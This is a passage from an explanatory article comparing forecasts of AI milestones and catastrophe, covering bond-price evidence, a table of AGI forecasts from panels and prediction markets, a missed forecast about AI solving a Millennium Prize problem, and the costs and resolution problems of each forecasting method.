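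Comparing assets that pay out on the same date could rule out some explanations for the falling yields. For example, fear of extinction would reduce the prices of an inflation-protected bond and an unprotected one in the same proportion, since neither payment would be of use to anyone. If the ratio between the prices changed, something else must have caused the change. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't distinguish among the main explanations with their data, so the study doesn't provide a probability of catastrophe.

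### Comparing forecasts of the same event

Forecasts of AGI range from 1% to about 50%, but the questions differ a great deal.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists | 1% |
| Experts, 2022 | The same | 9% |
| Kalshi traders, June 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | 46% |
| Manifold traders, 2026 | AGI arises before 2036 | 50% |
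| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees by 2039 that AGI exists | About 20% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | The same, by 2050 | About 40% |

The last two figures multiply the 80% chance of agreement before 2100 by the experts' median forecasts of when that agreement would come. LEAP's definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much as a person. OpenAI could announce AGI long before a system met that standard.

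Locked-up money probably doesn't explain the gap between Kalshi and the panel. Suppose a trader could earn 10% a year elsewhere and thought an announcement before 2030 had a 20% chance. With Kalshi's 3.5% interest, that trader would have bought No in June if Yes had cost more than about 37 cents. Yes cost 46 cents, so differences in wording and in who was forecasting are more likely explanations.

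Sometimes the sources agreed and were all badly wrong. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, which is about 6% a year if the annual chance is constant. Todd put the chance of such a breakthrough by the end of 2027 at 7%. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the problems, found by its AI agents.

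This miss fits the wider pattern, although events with a 5% chance should sometimes happen. Averaging the forecasts wouldn't have corrected it, because they all erred in the same direction. It is unclear whether traders would have done better, because Todd's comparison ranks groups such as superforecasters, researchers and company leaders, but no real-money exchange.

Panels have the same trouble with resolution criteria as exchanges. LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. In July, Polymarket's traders gave a 31% chance that the government would remove access to another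 Anthropic model by the end of the year. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because the panel's question covered more governments and a longer period but a narrower kind of restriction.

Connecting milestones with harm is also difficult with every method, and none has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes. Of the methods compared here, only event markets require people to lock up money at a below-normal return, and only they depend on winners being able to collect after a disaster. Researchers can ask a panel about the death of a tenth of humanity without either problem, but its members lose little if they answer carelessly. Panels can also be slow and expensive. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, whereas an AI system can answer the same question almost immediately.
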